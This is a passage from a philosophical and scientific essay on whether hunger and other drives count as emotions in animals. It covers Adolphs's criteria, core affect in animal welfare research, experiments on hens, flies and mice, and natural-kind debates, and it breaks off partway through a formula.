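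Priority is a more promising way to separate emotions from drives. Adolphs and Andler base their account of it on Herbert Simon, who in 1967 described emotions as mechanisms that interrupt whatever a person or animal is doing. Their example is an antelope that stops grazing when it sees a lion. Ordinary hunger develops slowly and is part of the routine that the lion interrupts.

But this difference depends on urgency. Someone who can't breathe or who touches a hot stove will stop whatever she is doing, while a mild worry may interrupt nothing. Adolphs now thinks that even reflexes have priority over other behaviour, and that emotions inherited this priority from them. So priority can't distinguish emotions from everything else.

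Adolphs's 2026 list also mentions a "pushmi-pullyou representation" (more often spelled "pushmi-pullyu"), which both describes a situation and specifies what to do about it. Philosophers took the name from a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Adolphs compares the descriptive part to a map and the directive part to a blueprint. In a frightened mouse, the descriptive part might represent a hawk overhead, and the directive part might specify running to its nest.

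Hunger could also have both a map and a blueprint. The map would represent the body as short of energy, and the blueprint would direct the animal to find food. Hunger differs from the mouse's fear in that it represents the animal's body rather than its surroundings.

### Adolphs's exclusions

Adolphs uses this difference to exclude hunger, thirst and pain from the emotions. He also excludes startle because it is too undifferentiated, and moods because they are not phasic, meaning they don't come and go quickly in response to particular events.

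He also prefers to call the brain's general reward system motivational rather than emotional. He thinks its main role in positive emotions is to help animals learn which new cues go with events that already produce those emotions.

All these exclusions go beyond the four criteria. The persistence criterion requires an emotion to outlast its trigger, but moods are now excluded because they last too long. The differentiation requirement also needs a threshold. Adolphs says that positive emotions are "rather less differentiated" than negative ones, yet he counts mating and play among the core positive emotions. He doesn't explain how much differentiation is enough to include play but exclude startle.

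The requirement that an emotion be about the environment does the most to exclude drives. In 2014 Anderson and Adolphs allowed the trigger of an emotion to be "extrinsic or intrinsic to the organism". The two positions are compatible, since something inside the body could trigger an emotion about something outside it. But the newer requirement fits some fears badly, because they are not about the environment in any ordinary sense. A woman who finds a lump in her breast and worries that it is cancer is afraid of something in her own body, and the patients without an amygdala who panicked after inhaling carbon dioxide were afraid of suffocating.

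Adolphs could widen "environment" to include the body when a person perceives it as a source of danger. But thirst makes people notice a dry mouth, and severe thirst is dangerous. He would then need to explain why the woman's fear is about the lump but thirst is not about the lack of water.

### Is hunger about food?

People say they are hungry *for* things, which suggests that hunger can be about food. Food is part of the environment, so hunger would then meet the requirement after all. Paul and Mendl even illustrate the scalability of emotion with a food-deprived rat that presses a lever faster, or for longer, to get food.

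Shargel argues that such talk is misleading. He thinks that when someone says she is hungry for ice cream, she means that she desires ice cream and that hunger has strengthened the desire. Hunger itself strengthens the desire to eat in general. This would help Adolphs, but Shargel thinks fear works the same way. When a man runs from a spider, fear has strengthened his general desire to avoid danger, and his desires and beliefs explain why he runs from the spider in particular.

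Shargel's test is whether a state affects thought and behaviour in ways that are specific to its supposed object. Beliefs and desires pass easily, because nobody can predict what a person will do without knowing *what* that person desires. Shargel argues that basic emotions such as fear and anger fail.

His main evidence is an experiment by DeSteno and colleagues. Participants described an event that had made them angry, sad or happy. They then estimated how often certain things happen, such as how many of 20,000 drivers on American highways would be sharply cut off by another driver that day. If anger affects judgements about offences in general, angry participants should overestimate such offences. Angry participants who disliked mental effort did overestimate them, but those who enjoyed mental effort gave estimates that were too low.

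DeSteno and colleagues concluded that an emotion automatically biases every judgement of the relevant kind. People who notice the bias try to correct it, and some overcorrect. Shargel adds that if a person's anger seems to concern only the man who insulted her, this is because she has suppressed its effects on everyone else.

The experiment is good evidence that anger spreads beyond its source, but weaker evidence that anger has no special connection to its source. As Shargel describes it, the experiment didn't test how participants judged the people who had angered them. A critic could also say that the original emotion had faded into a mood by the time the participants made their estimates. Shargel admits that he can't rule out an additional, object-specific effect, and argues only that the evidence doesn't require one.

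Anxiety raises a similar problem, even without an experiment. Someone can wake up anxious and be unable to identify anything she is anxious about, and a dose of the hormone cholecystokinin can cause a panic attack. Adolphs places anxiety, fear and panic on one scale of intensity, so he can hardly deny that anxiety is an emotion. Some philosophers think that states that seem to have no object actually have a very general one. Peter Goldie thought that moods are about the whole world, and Carolyn Price thinks that moods "watch out" for particular objects of a certain kind. An anxious person might similarly be watching for danger.

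This is a plausible account of anxiety, but a hungry animal is on the lookout for food in the same way. If an emotion must be about one particular thing, neither anxiety nor hunger is an emotion, and fear may not be one either if Shargel is right. If an emotion can be about a general kind of thing, hunger meets the requirement as well as anxiety does.

### A test for flies

To find a formal object in a fly, an experimenter would look for a state that many kinds of danger produce and harmless events do not. A response to one specific trigger would not be enough. Hunting in larval zebrafish is coordinated and persistent, but Adolphs denies that it expresses an emotion, because particular movements of the prey trigger it too rigidly. A similar response to a shadow and to the smell of a predator would be better evidence that a fly represents danger.

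Evidence that a state has a particular object is harder to get. Carry-over from one situation to another doesn't help, because Shargel expects such general effects from a state without a particular object. The threatened flies that ran from a visual object they would normally have ignored fit his view. A state could still affect responses to its object more than responses to other things, and an experimenter could look for that difference.

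Suppose that a fly has learned that two shapes, A and B, are equally dangerous. The experimenter then frightens the fly with A alone and measures how strongly it avoids each shape. A simple model of its avoidance is

*R*ₐ = *gD*ₐ + *c* and *R*ᵦ = *gD*ᵦ,

where *D* is how dangerous the fly has learned each shape to be, *g* is the general effect of fear, and *c* is any extra effect on the thing the fly is afraid of. The difference is

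*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ = *g*(*D*ₐ − *D*ᵦ) + *c*.

If the shapes are equally dangerous, the first term disappears and any difference must come from *c*. Otherwise, fear could make the fly avoid A more than B just by magnifying what it had already learned.

The fly's visual system might also have become more sensitive to A because the fly had just seen it. To rule this out, the experimenter could first teach the fly that each shape goes with a different odour, frighten it with shape A, and then test it with the odours alone. The experimenter could also hide A behind one of two identical screens. If the fly kept away from that screen only while it was frightened, its state would be tracking something it could no longer see.

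Flies may not be able to learn all this, so failure would not prove that their fear has no object. Success would prove that the state is an emotion only if hunger failed an equivalent test. To test hunger, an experimenter could let a hungry fly taste one of two equally good foods, remove both, and record where it searches. If hunger made the fly search mainly for the food it had just tasted, hunger would also have a particular object by this standard.

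## Core affect as a rival framework in animal welfare science

A hungry hen is badly off whether or not her hunger is about food, and whether or not anyone calls it an emotion. Animal welfare researchers therefore often start by asking how good or bad an animal's state is and how aroused the animal is. Its overall position on these two dimensions, valence and arousal, is its core affect.

The psychologist James Russell developed the idea of core affect to describe what people report about their feelings. Mendl, Burman and Paul adapted it to other animals in 2010, and Mendl and Paul (2020), in *Animal affect and decision-making*, developed it into a theory of how animals choose what to do. Like Rolls, they start from rewards and punishers, so an experimenter doesn't need to know what an animal feels. But Rolls used rewards and punishers to define emotions, whereas Mendl and Paul use them to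 define affective states in general, which affects how hunger is classified.

### Two axes and two diagonals

On Russell's plane, valence runs from negative on the left to positive on the right, and arousal from low at the bottom to high at the top. Joy is in the upper right, calm in the lower right, sadness in the lower left and fear in the upper left.

Mendl, Burman and Paul, among others, drew two diagonals across the plane. The reward-seeking diagonal runs from sadness up to joy and represents the activity of brain systems that acquire rewards. The punishment-avoiding diagonal runs from calm up to fear and represents the activity of systems that avoid harm. Each lies at 45 degrees to the axes, so if *V* is an animal's valence and *A* its arousal, its positions on the reward and punishment diagonals are

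*R* = (*A* + *V*)/√2 and *P* = (*A* − *V*)/√2.

Solving for valence and arousal gives

*V* = (*R* − *P*)/√2 and *A* = (*R* + *P*)/√2.

Valence therefore depends on the difference between the two systems' activity, and arousal on their sum. Finding food raises *R*, which increases both valence and arousal. Seeing a predator raises *P*, which increases arousal but lowers valence.

The evidence for separate reward and punishment systems is uneven. Mendl and Paul consider dopamine neurons in the midbrain a good candidate for the reward system, but they find weaker evidence that serotonin plays the matching role for punishment. Some brain areas, perhaps many, respond to both reward and punishment.

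Some predictions based on the diagonals are also wrong. An animal that fails to get an expected reward should move down the reward diagonal and become less aroused, but such animals often become more active and sometimes attack others. Relief should be calm, yet farm animals that leave cramped, barren pens may play vigorously. Mendl and Paul suggest that frustration and relief may both begin with a burst of arousal. This fits the observations better, but researchers can then no longer assign each kind of event to a single quadrant.

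### Mood as a running summary

In this framework, an emotion-like state is a brief movement across the plane after a particular event. A mood is the animal's resting position, which reflects its history of good and bad events. Mendl and Paul propose that older events count for less, without committing themselves to a formula. The simplest one is

*M*ₙₑₓₜ = λ*M* + (1 − λ)*E*,

where *M* is the current mood, *E* is the position produced by the latest event, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the past fades. If λ is 0.9, an event ten steps back counts about a third as much as the latest one. Mood would then work like the leaky integrator that described flies under a shadow.

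Such a summary is useful because a place that was dangerous yesterday is probably still dangerous today. Mendl and Paul imagine a rat that has recently met many predators and found little food. When it hears a rustle in the grass, which could come from prey or a snake, its bad mood makes it more likely to run away. Judgement bias tests, such as those on stressed bees, rely on the same reasoning.

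Mood may instead depend on whether events turn out better or worse than expected. Studies of people support this idea, but an initial analysis in animals did not. If expectations determine mood, an animal in steadily good housing might be in no better a mood than one that has got used to poor housing.

### Where a hungry animal belongs

The reward-and-punisher definition gives the following positions.

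| Animal's situation | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened by a predator | Upper left | It expects a punisher |
| Safe after an escape | Lower right | An expected punisher did not arrive |
| Hungry and smelling food | Upper right | It expects a reward |
| Hungry after a failed search | Lower left | An expected reward did not arrive |
| Hungry, if hunger itself is a punisher | Upper left | The punisher is present |
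| Eating | Upper right | The reward has arrived |
| Fed and resting, if hunger was a punisher | Lower right | The punisher has ended |

A hungry animal's position on the core affect plane changes as its state changes. If its hunger works as a punisher, as Betley and colleagues' experiments on mice suggest, it is in the same quadrant as a threatened animal. Once it has eaten and settled down, it moves to the quadrant of an animal that has escaped a threat.

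Researchers using the core affect framework don't have to separate these cases into drives and emotions. Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, explicitly count the positive and negative parts of sensations and motivations as affective states, along with emotions and moods. Hunger and fear both change an animal's position in the same core affect space.

Mendl and Paul place one part of hunger, low blood sugar, outside the core affect plane. In their theory, it belongs to the animal's "internal status", along with temperature and hormone levels. Internal status affects how valuable an outcome would be to the animal, while mood affects how likely the animal thinks the outcome is. If a meal has value *v* and the animal expects to get it with probability *p*, the meal's expected value is *pv*. Hunger raises *v*, and a bad mood may lower *p*.

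This distinguishes a bodily need from a mood, but it does not separate drives from emotions, because fear can be divided in the same way. Mendl and Paul also treat the sight of a snake as information separate from the animal's position on the plane. In both cases, information about a problem contributes to a state that is good or bad for the animal.

### What welfare researchers gain and lose

Someone choosing between two ways of keeping hens may have to weigh hunger in one against fear in the other. Excluding hunger because it isn't an emotion would leave out something that matters to the hens. Core affect puts both on a common scale, and researchers can apply it to very different species. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes*, for example, adopts the same four basic states, based on whether a reward or a punisher arrives or fails to arrive.

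Researchers still have to find out how the animal responds to its situation. Paul and Mendl warn that male emperor penguins and polar bears fast as a normal part of the year and may not suffer the chronic hunger that a fasting person would. Lack of food is therefore not enough to place an animal on the left, negative side of the plane. Better evidence would be that the animal works to end its condition.

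The drawback of a common scale is that very different states can have the same position on it. A person who reports fear and a person who reports anger may both describe a highly aroused, unpleasant state. The difference matters to a farmer because a frightened animal may need somewhere to hide, while an aggressive one may need to be kept apart from its rivals.

Mendl and Paul can separate the two by putting anger near the middle of the valence axis, or slightly to the right, because anger often involves approach. But an angry animal could then have the same values as a hungry animal that wants to reach food beside a predator. Both could have *R* = 1 and *P* = 1, which gives high arousal and neutral valence. Reporting *R* and *P* instead of *V* and *A* would not help, since each pair can be calculated from the other. To tell these animals apart, an observer needs to know what each is responding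 to or what it is trying to do.

### Are discrete emotions compatible with core affect?

Dimensional theories describe emotions by their positions on scales such as valence and arousal. According to discrete theories, those positions don't identify which emotion an animal has, because fear, anger and a few other emotions come from distinct brain systems, such as Panksepp's FEAR and RAGE.

Adolphs thinks that the discrete and dimensional accounts are compatible. One brain could be organised in both ways, and the anatomy in his 2026 article gives some support to each. He reports that one part of the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, is involved in defence against predators, and a neighbouring part in defence against members of the animal's own species. Discrete theorists would expect such specialised circuits. He also cites evidence from rodents that separate parts of the nucleus accumbens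 and the orbitofrontal cortex may produce positive and negative behaviour, as a dimensional theorist might expect.

Constructionists, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, would reply that treating the dimensional account as compatible with an inherited fear system understates the disagreement. They hold that no such system exists and that a person's brain constructs fear by interpreting core affect using context and past experience.

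Mendl and Paul present the dispute as one about causes. Core affect may come first and become fear when the animal adds information about its situation. Or separate systems for fear, anger and so on may come first, with core affect summarizing their activity. Each could also influence the other. Adolphs is right that a scientist can describe one animal as both "afraid" and "aroused and negative", but this doesn't show which state produces the other.

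In 2025 Paul and Mendl proposed a compromise that makes valence the primary way of classifying animals' states, with discrete emotions as subdivisions, each with its own set of behaviours and bodily changes. They give valence priority because reward, punishment, approach and withdrawal are basic to animal life. That is a good reason to expect valence in many species, but it doesn't show that a frightened mouse's brain computes valence before it produces fear.

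An experiment by Balleine and colleagues suggests how to investigate the question. Rats press a lever less for a food they have come to associate with illness. An anti-nausea drug prevented this change when the rats received it along with the drug that made them ill, but not when they received it just before deciding whether to press.

Dickinson and Balleine concluded that the brain represents a food's badness differently when an animal experiences the food than when it later makes a choice. Mendl and Paul propose instead that the anti-nausea drug may have blocked nausea, a specific state, while leaving a more general negative value that still guided the choice. They suggest repeating the test with a drug that reduces negative states more broadly, such as one for anxiety. If the rats then pressed the lever normally, a general negative state would probably be contributing to their decision.

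### Four criteria and two coordinates

The two frameworks overlap, but they do different jobs.

| Feature | Four criteria | Core affect |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | A higher degree must change behaviour | Every state has a degree of valence and arousal |
| Valence | The state must be positive or negative, in a disputed sense | The horizontal axis, based on what the animal works for or avoids |
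| Persistence | The state must outlast its stimulus | Emotion-like states can be brief, while moods carry the effects of past events |
| Generalization | The state must have many causes and many effects | All rewards and punishers act on the same axes, and mood affects many decisions |
| Arousal | Not a separate criterion | The vertical axis |

An isolated reflex fails the four criteria, but an animal always has some position on the core affect plane, just as the air in a room always has some temperature and humidity. Having a position therefore cannot show that an animal has an emotion. Core affect has the advantage that neither hunger nor generalized arousal is a counterexample to it. Generalized arousal can sit directly above the centre of the plane, with no valence.

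*Cognitive appraisal of environmental stimuli induces emotion-like states in fish* hides this difference by using "central emotion states" as another name for core affect states. A position defined by valence and arousal also lacks an object. In *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) distinguish emotions from moods partly by the specific targets emotions have, but you can't tell from a frightened hen's valence and arousal whether she is afraid of a fox or a farmer.

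### Hens that avoided water but not a snake

Welfare researchers have also used the four criteria. In *Examining affective structure in chickens*, Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018) tried to measure all four with one test. They divided 48 laying hens into four groups of 12 and exposed each group to a different mild stimulus: puffs of air, sprays of water, a robotic toy snake, or recordings of other hens' alarm calls.

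The hens learned about these stimuli in a box with a red side and a yellow side, each with one plain and one striped chamber. On each of three days, a hen spent five minutes with her stimulus in one chamber, and five minutes without it in the chamber with the same pattern on the other side. The following week, she could move freely around the box for ten minutes a day on three consecutive days.

Paul and colleagues compared the time the hen spent in each chamber with her preferences before training. Avoiding the stimulus chamber indicated negative valence, and the size of the change indicated intensity. They measured persistence by how many days the avoidance continued. For generalization, they checked whether she also avoided the neighbouring chamber, which had the same colour but a different pattern.

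Hens that had experienced air puffs reduced their time in the stimulus chamber by a median of 19 percentage points on the first day and 18 on the second, with no significant change on the third. Water spray reduced it by 20, 18 and 21 points on the three days. The snake and the alarm calls produced no significant avoidance.

The results for generalization were unclear. The air-puff hens avoided the neighbouring chamber only on the third day, when they no longer significantly avoided the stimulus chamber. The water-spray hens did not avoid the neighbouring chamber, but on the first day they spent more time in the chamber that differed in both colour and pattern.

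Paul and colleagues conclude that intensity and persistence may vary independently, since both stimuli produced about the same initial avoidance but the effect of water lasted longer. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not compare the two groups directly and one air-puff hen was missing on the third day. More importantly, every hen had another session with her stimulus and another without it shortly before each test. A hen that avoided the chamber on the third day had been sprayed earlier that day, so the test measured how long learned avoidance continued with daily reminders and did not show that an internal state outlasted the spray.

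The test is better evidence of valence because the hens avoided a place they associated with the stimulus, rather than just flinching from the spray. But it doesn't show that they had an emotion rather than a drive or an unpleasant sensation. Paul and colleagues chose air and water partly because repeated cooling could use up a hen's energy and damage her feathers. They chose the snake and the alarm calls as signs of predators. By Adolphs's standard, the snake should have been the better candidate for causing an emotion, since a response to it would be about a danger in the environment. Yet the hens avoided only the places where something had touched their bodies.

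The toy snake may not have frightened the hens, and free movement may have given them a reassuring sense of control. They may also have wanted both to inspect the snake and to keep away from it. Whatever the reason, a core affect theorist can count both the spray and the air puffs as negative without deciding what kind of state they caused.

### Flies that were lonely, rejected or shocked

The 2026 study of fruit flies by Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues combines the two frameworks more directly. They plotted the effects of many treatments on a plane like Russell's, using wall-following to measure valence and walking distance to measure arousal. They then argued that the results also fit the four criteria.

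To study social isolation, they kept males alone on food and tested them after two and four days. The longer the flies had been alone, the more they walked and the closer they stayed to the wall. To study sexual deprivation, they housed previously mated males in all-male groups. These flies also walked more. The shocked flies received ten 1.2-second shocks of 90 volts at one-minute intervals.

Most treatments fell in the upper-left quadrant, which people associate with fear or stress, or in the lower-right, which they associate with calm. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues call this distribution "remarkably similar" to that of human emotions. *eLife*, which published the paper, judged the behavioural data solid and considered the systematic comparison of stressors the study's main advance.

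However, the pattern partly reflects how they made the plot. They compared stressed flies with the same group before the stress, but recovering flies with the group when it was stressed. Suppose deprivation changes a group's position by **d**, and recovery reverses a fraction *f* of that change. The plot then shows one point near **d** and another near −*f***d**, in the opposite quadrant. A recovering fly can therefore appear "calm" when it is still more agitated than before the stress. Any reversible treatment that increased both walking and wall-following would produce points in these two quadrants, whether or not it affected an emotion.

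The position of the sexually deprived flies is also uncertain. The main text reports that males kept without females stayed closer to the wall, and that mating reversed this. But a figure legend reports no significant change during deprivation and an increase in wall-following after mating. If the legend is right, the flies' position on the valence axis does not fit the idea that deprivation is bad and mating is good.

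A second series of shocks the next day put the flies in the lower-left quadrant, which people associate with depression. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which animals become less active after shocks they cannot escape. But according to another figure legend, the second series had a smaller effect on wall-following than the first. Getting used to the shocks would explain this at least as well as depression would.

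Starvation falls in the same quadrant as the first shocks, so we cannot tell from the plane alone whether a fly is in an emotional state or lacks something it needs. Isolation is also ambiguous. The isolated males had food but no females, and the experimenters ended the isolation by adding as many females as males. The recovery could have come from company, from mating or from both.

The evidence on the other criteria has similar gaps. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues infer scalability because longer isolation had larger effects, and persistence because most treatments came before the test. But each fly was tested alone and without food, so isolation and starvation continued during the test. Tapping the arena gives better evidence of persistence, because the flies walked more and kept closer to the wall after the tapping stopped, although both effects disappeared within 30 minutes.

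As for generalization, many treatments produced similar changes, but the researchers admit that this may largely reflect the set-up, because very different states could easily look alike with only two measures. They also note that they had no bodily measure of arousal. Other researchers have recorded the heart rate of tethered flies, which slows when the flies freeze and speeds up when they run from a looming threat.

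Swapping the remedies would be a better test of deprivation. An experimenter could give starved flies company but no food, and isolated flies sugar but no company. If food calmed only the starved flies and company calmed only the isolated ones, each state would look like a drive tied to a particular need. If either reward shifted both groups toward positive valence, the flies would seem to share a more general negative state, as core affect theorists would expect, though that state could still be a mood rather than an emotion.

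## Whether emotion and motivation lie on a continuum

Anyone looking for the feature that separates fear from hunger assumes that a boundary exists. One view is that the boundary is sharp because every emotion has some feature that no drive has. Adolphs's requirement that an emotion be about the environment would draw such a boundary. A second view is that emotions are clusters of features that usually occur together, none of them essential. A third is that drives and emotions lie on a continuum with no natural gap, so where to draw a line between them is a choice.

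Similar disagreements exist in other sciences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses chemical elements to illustrate sharply defined categories, biological species to illustrate clusters, and psychiatric categories to illustrate the view that scientists can legitimately classify the same things in many ways.

Hunger is a bigger problem for a sharp boundary between emotion and motivation than for the cluster or continuum views, because one good counterexample can refute a proposed criterion. On the cluster view, hunger could share most of emotions' features and still belong to a neighbouring cluster. On the continuum view, hunger resembles fear in many respects, and whether it is "really" an emotion is a question about what the word means.

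### Clusters and what holds them together

A natural kind is a category that reflects a division in nature, so what scientists learn about some members helps them predict what others will be like. Scarantino (2012), in *How to define emotions scientifically*, gives water as an example. Chemists can expect what they discover about one sample to be true of the next. "Things taller than one metre" is not a natural kind, because what biologists learn about giraffes is unlikely to be true of lampposts.

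Philosophers traditionally expected a natural kind to have a strict definition, a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else does. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that many scientific categories are instead homeostatic property clusters, sets of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps bringing them together. "Homeostatic" here refers to that mechanism, not to bodily needs.

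Boyd's main example is species. Members of a species resemble one another imperfectly, and interbreeding helps maintain the resemblance by spreading genes through the population. But new species evolve through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so insisting on a precise border would misrepresent how species arise.

Scarantino applies this account to basic emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman had expected each basic emotion to trigger a fixed set of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions, but decades of research found that responses vary widely. Scarantino therefore proposes that in fear, an evolved program for dealing with danger makes some responses more likely but none certain. The program is the mechanism that holds the cluster together, and different episodes of fear can show different parts of it.

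This gives fear one cluster and anger another, but doesn't put them together in a larger cluster that excludes hunger. That would require a mechanism that fear and anger share and hunger lacks. Scarantino does not propose one, and he argued in 2012 that "emotion" is not a natural kind. He thinks even "anger" covers states so different that a single theory is unlikely to fit them all. For example, babies as young as five months get angry when someone restrains them. Among the Gururumba of New Guinea, a newly married man may behave aggressively in a ritualized way that his community attributes to a bite from a dead person's spirit, and the elders then reduce his social obligations.

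Boyd's cluster account also doesn't specify how many properties the members of a kind must share or how closely they must match. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, describes a dispute that the account therefore can't settle. Louis Charland and Paul Griffiths both accept the account, but Charland thinks emotions form a kind because they are all felt evaluations, while Griffiths thinks this category is too broad.

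Taylor suggests looking at which categories support successful predictions. In research on lambs, the general idea that emotions involve evaluation gave scientists a reason to look for emotional behaviour, but the predictions they tested were more specific. A sudden event should startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, and an unfamiliar event should draw its gaze and make its heart rate more variable. Both predictions succeeded, but neither relied on a property that all emotions share, and the first concerned startle, which Adolphs does not count as an emotion. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotion is a natural kind.

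### Cases in between

Adolphs's main example of a state between reflexes and emotions is bird courtship, which persists but tends to be all-or-none. Another is defensive displays, in which animals make themselves look larger or imitate something poisonous. Most of these displays depend on a narrow circuit that links one kind of trigger to one response, but some are more flexible and sensitive to context. Adolphs thinks the group may include primitive emotions, depending on how scientists classify them.

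He expects other species to have some of the features found in humans, and he doubts that evolution added those features in a fixed order. He therefore suspects that where to draw the line between true emotions and other states may be a matter of convention.

However, that suspicion is about the line between reflexes and emotions. Hunger comes in many degrees and affects much of the brain and body, so it is not halfway between a knee jerk and fear. Adolphs excludes it for a different reason, that it is not about something in the environment. He makes a similar concession about such exclusions, writing that "we can label these categories as we like", though he finds the distinctions useful.

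If drives and emotions lie on a continuum, there should be intermediate cases. Hunger for air is a good candidate because it reflects a bodily need, as thirst does, but can become urgent within seconds and cause panic, even in people without an amygdala. Pain is another candidate, since it concerns the body but often has a cause outside it.

These cases might instead combine two distinct states rather than fall between them. Someone who is suffocating, for example, may have a drive to breathe and a separate fear of dying. The meta-analysis described earlier gives some support to this interpretation, because it linked the intensity and the unpleasantness of breathlessness to different brain regions. A treatment that removed the fear but left the urge to breathe unchanged would provide better evidence.

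### Eight states compared

The table applies the original four criteria and three of Adolphs's later requirements to eight states. "External" means the state concerns something in the environment, "differentiated" means it varies enough between situations, and "phasic" means it comes and goes quickly in response to particular events. A question mark means researchers disagree or the evidence is unclear.

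| State | Scalability | Valence | Persistence | Generalization | External | Differentiated | Phasic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Anger | Yes | Yes, sign disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pain | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Hunger | Yes | Yes, sign disputed | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Thirst | Yes | Yes, sign disputed | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
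| Startle | Yes | ? | No | ? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Bird courtship | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes |

Even fear has a question mark, because people can fear a lump in their own body. Hunger has question marks for persistence, because the best evidence comes from artificial stimulation, and for generalization, because its causes may all amount to a lack of energy. The differentiation column has so many question marks because Adolphs doesn't say how much differentiation is enough.

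The entry for the scalability of courtship is contested because of research on mice. Researchers had treated a female rodent's sexual receptivity as either present or absent, based on whether she adopts a particular reflexive posture. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) analysed 74 encounters between female and male mice. Accepting behaviour gradually became more likely during an encounter, so receptivity came in degrees. It also persisted, since females spent 23% of the time between bouts of copulation behaving socially towards the male.

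This shows that a state can look all-or-none because researchers measured only one response. Finer measurements of birds might show degrees too. But birds' displays may be more rigid than mating in mice, so the evidence from mice doesn't refute Adolphs's claim about birds.

Only the "phasic" column separates fear and anger from both hunger and thirst without relying on an entry marked with a question mark. But this criterion would group startle with the emotions and mood with the drives. It may also be unreliable for appetite, since the smell of bread can make someone want to eat within seconds.

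Adolphs excludes different states for different reasons. An isolated startle doesn't persist, bird courtship has narrow triggers, and moods last too long. This counts against a sharp boundary based on any one of these features. There is also no obvious way to rank a mood against a startle on a single scale from less to more emotional, so any continuum would have several dimensions.

Fear and anger have the fullest rows in the table, but this is weak evidence for the cluster view because Adolphs derived his list partly from the features that undisputed emotions share. A table based on the features of drives, such as arising from a bodily need and ending when the need is met, would probably have its fullest rows for hunger and thirst.

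### What a definition is for

Paul and Mendl distinguish descriptive definitions, which record how people use a word, from prescriptive ones, which specify what a scientist intends to study. This distinction explains why the choice of features matters. English speakers use "emotion" for something separate from motivation, so a descriptive definition has good reason to leave out hunger. But Paul and Mendl think such a definition is too centred on humans to identify emotions in other species. Their own descriptive definition uses words such as "usually" and "often", which reflect the vagueness of ordinary usage.

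Which animals count as having emotions depends on the prescriptive definition used. Fruit flies and perhaps roundworms may meet the four criteria. Rolls's definition includes only animals capable of instrumental learning. A third definition, based on Dickinson and Balleine's work, requires goal-directed learning, which Paul and Mendl expect in many mammals and birds but not in much of the rest of the animal kingdom. Paul and Mendl compare emotional processes to the layers of an onion and don't consider any of the three definitions superior.

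The definitions are therefore useful for different questions. Researchers can use the four criteria to identify animals with lasting internal states that organise behaviour, but they need a test of goal-directed learning to find out which animals can represent how good a particular reward is. A fly could pass one and fail the other without contradiction.

Some definitions are still better than others. Scarantino assesses a scientific replacement for an everyday category by whether it is similar enough to the original and whether it supports interesting generalizations. If hunger meets the four criteria, the criteria do poorly on similarity, because most people don't call hunger an emotion. They may still support interesting generalizations, as the experiments on mice and flies suggest, but the state they identify might need another name.

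### "Affective internal states"

Some neuroscientists now use a different name, "affective internal states". Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, including Anderson, use it in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (2025) for the states that accompany mating, aggression and defence against predators. They say only that such states "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans".

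They propose that the hypothalamus encodes the intensity and duration of these states with approximate line attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a group of neurons tends to return. Speaking to The Transmitter, Anderson compared attractors to valleys in a landscape. In a line attractor, the valley has a nearly flat floor, so activity can rest for a while at any point along it. The activity's position along the floor can represent how intense the state is.

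Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they recorded from neurons in 15 female mice during mating. In a simplified model, the activity has a component *x*₁ along the line and another, *x*₂, across it:

*dx*₁/*dt* = *s*(*t*) − *x*₁/τ₁ and *dx*₂/*dt* = −*x*₂/τ₂,

where *s*(*t*) is the input from contact with the male, and τ₁ is much larger than τ₂. The average time constants in the mice were about 111 seconds for the slowest component and 25 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along the line therefore built up over repeated contacts, while other changes faded sooner. When Liu and colleagues briefly inhibited the neurons in three mice, activity moved off the line and then returned to it.

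The equation for *x*₁ is the leaky integrator that described flies under a shadow, and the build-up of hunger in mice has the same form. A line attractor could explain how a state comes in degrees and persists, but hunger might work the same way. The mechanism isn't even specific to states that are good or bad for the animal, since researchers have proposed continuous attractors for eye position and head direction (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024, *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*).

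Line attractors do not encode all the states that Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) studied. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, they found a line attractor that tracked the escalation of aggression in mice, but neurons in another part of the hypothalamus encoded mating with rotating patterns of activity.

The term "affective internal state" leaves open whether a state is an emotion or a drive. Liu and colleagues describe the state they found as "sexual arousal or drive", and in animal welfare science "affective" already covers hunger as well as fear. Researchers studying how neurons sustain a state can reasonably leave the question open, but this is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether results from aggressive mice apply to human anger.

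The category is broader still without the word "affective". The review *The emergence and influence of internal states* (2022) includes hunger, fear, arousal and motivation among internal states, and lists persistence, scalability, generalizability and valence among their characteristic properties. These are the four features that Anderson and Adolphs proposed for emotions, and the review applies them to a class that includes hunger.

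### Does a blurred line mean there is no difference?

Emotions and drives can really differ even if some states fall between them, just as two species can be distinct despite intermediate populations. On Boyd's account, a real category can have unclear borders because the mechanism that holds its features together may work only partly in some cases.

A category can also be partly natural and partly conventional. Boyd contrasts genes, whose definition should depend mostly on biology, with fish forks, whose definition is largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State falls between them because it depends both on consent, which psychologists can study, and on rules about who may perform the ceremony. "Emotion" may be a mixed category too. Scientists could discover that fear and anger share something that hunger lacks and still have to decide whether to count pain as an emotion.

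But the possibility of a real difference is not evidence for one. Finding that the features of emotions tend to occur together would not be enough, because they could do so along a smooth gradient. Suppose that each state has a position *z* on a scale from drive-like to emotion-like, and that its score on feature *k* is

*x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*z* + *e*ₖ,

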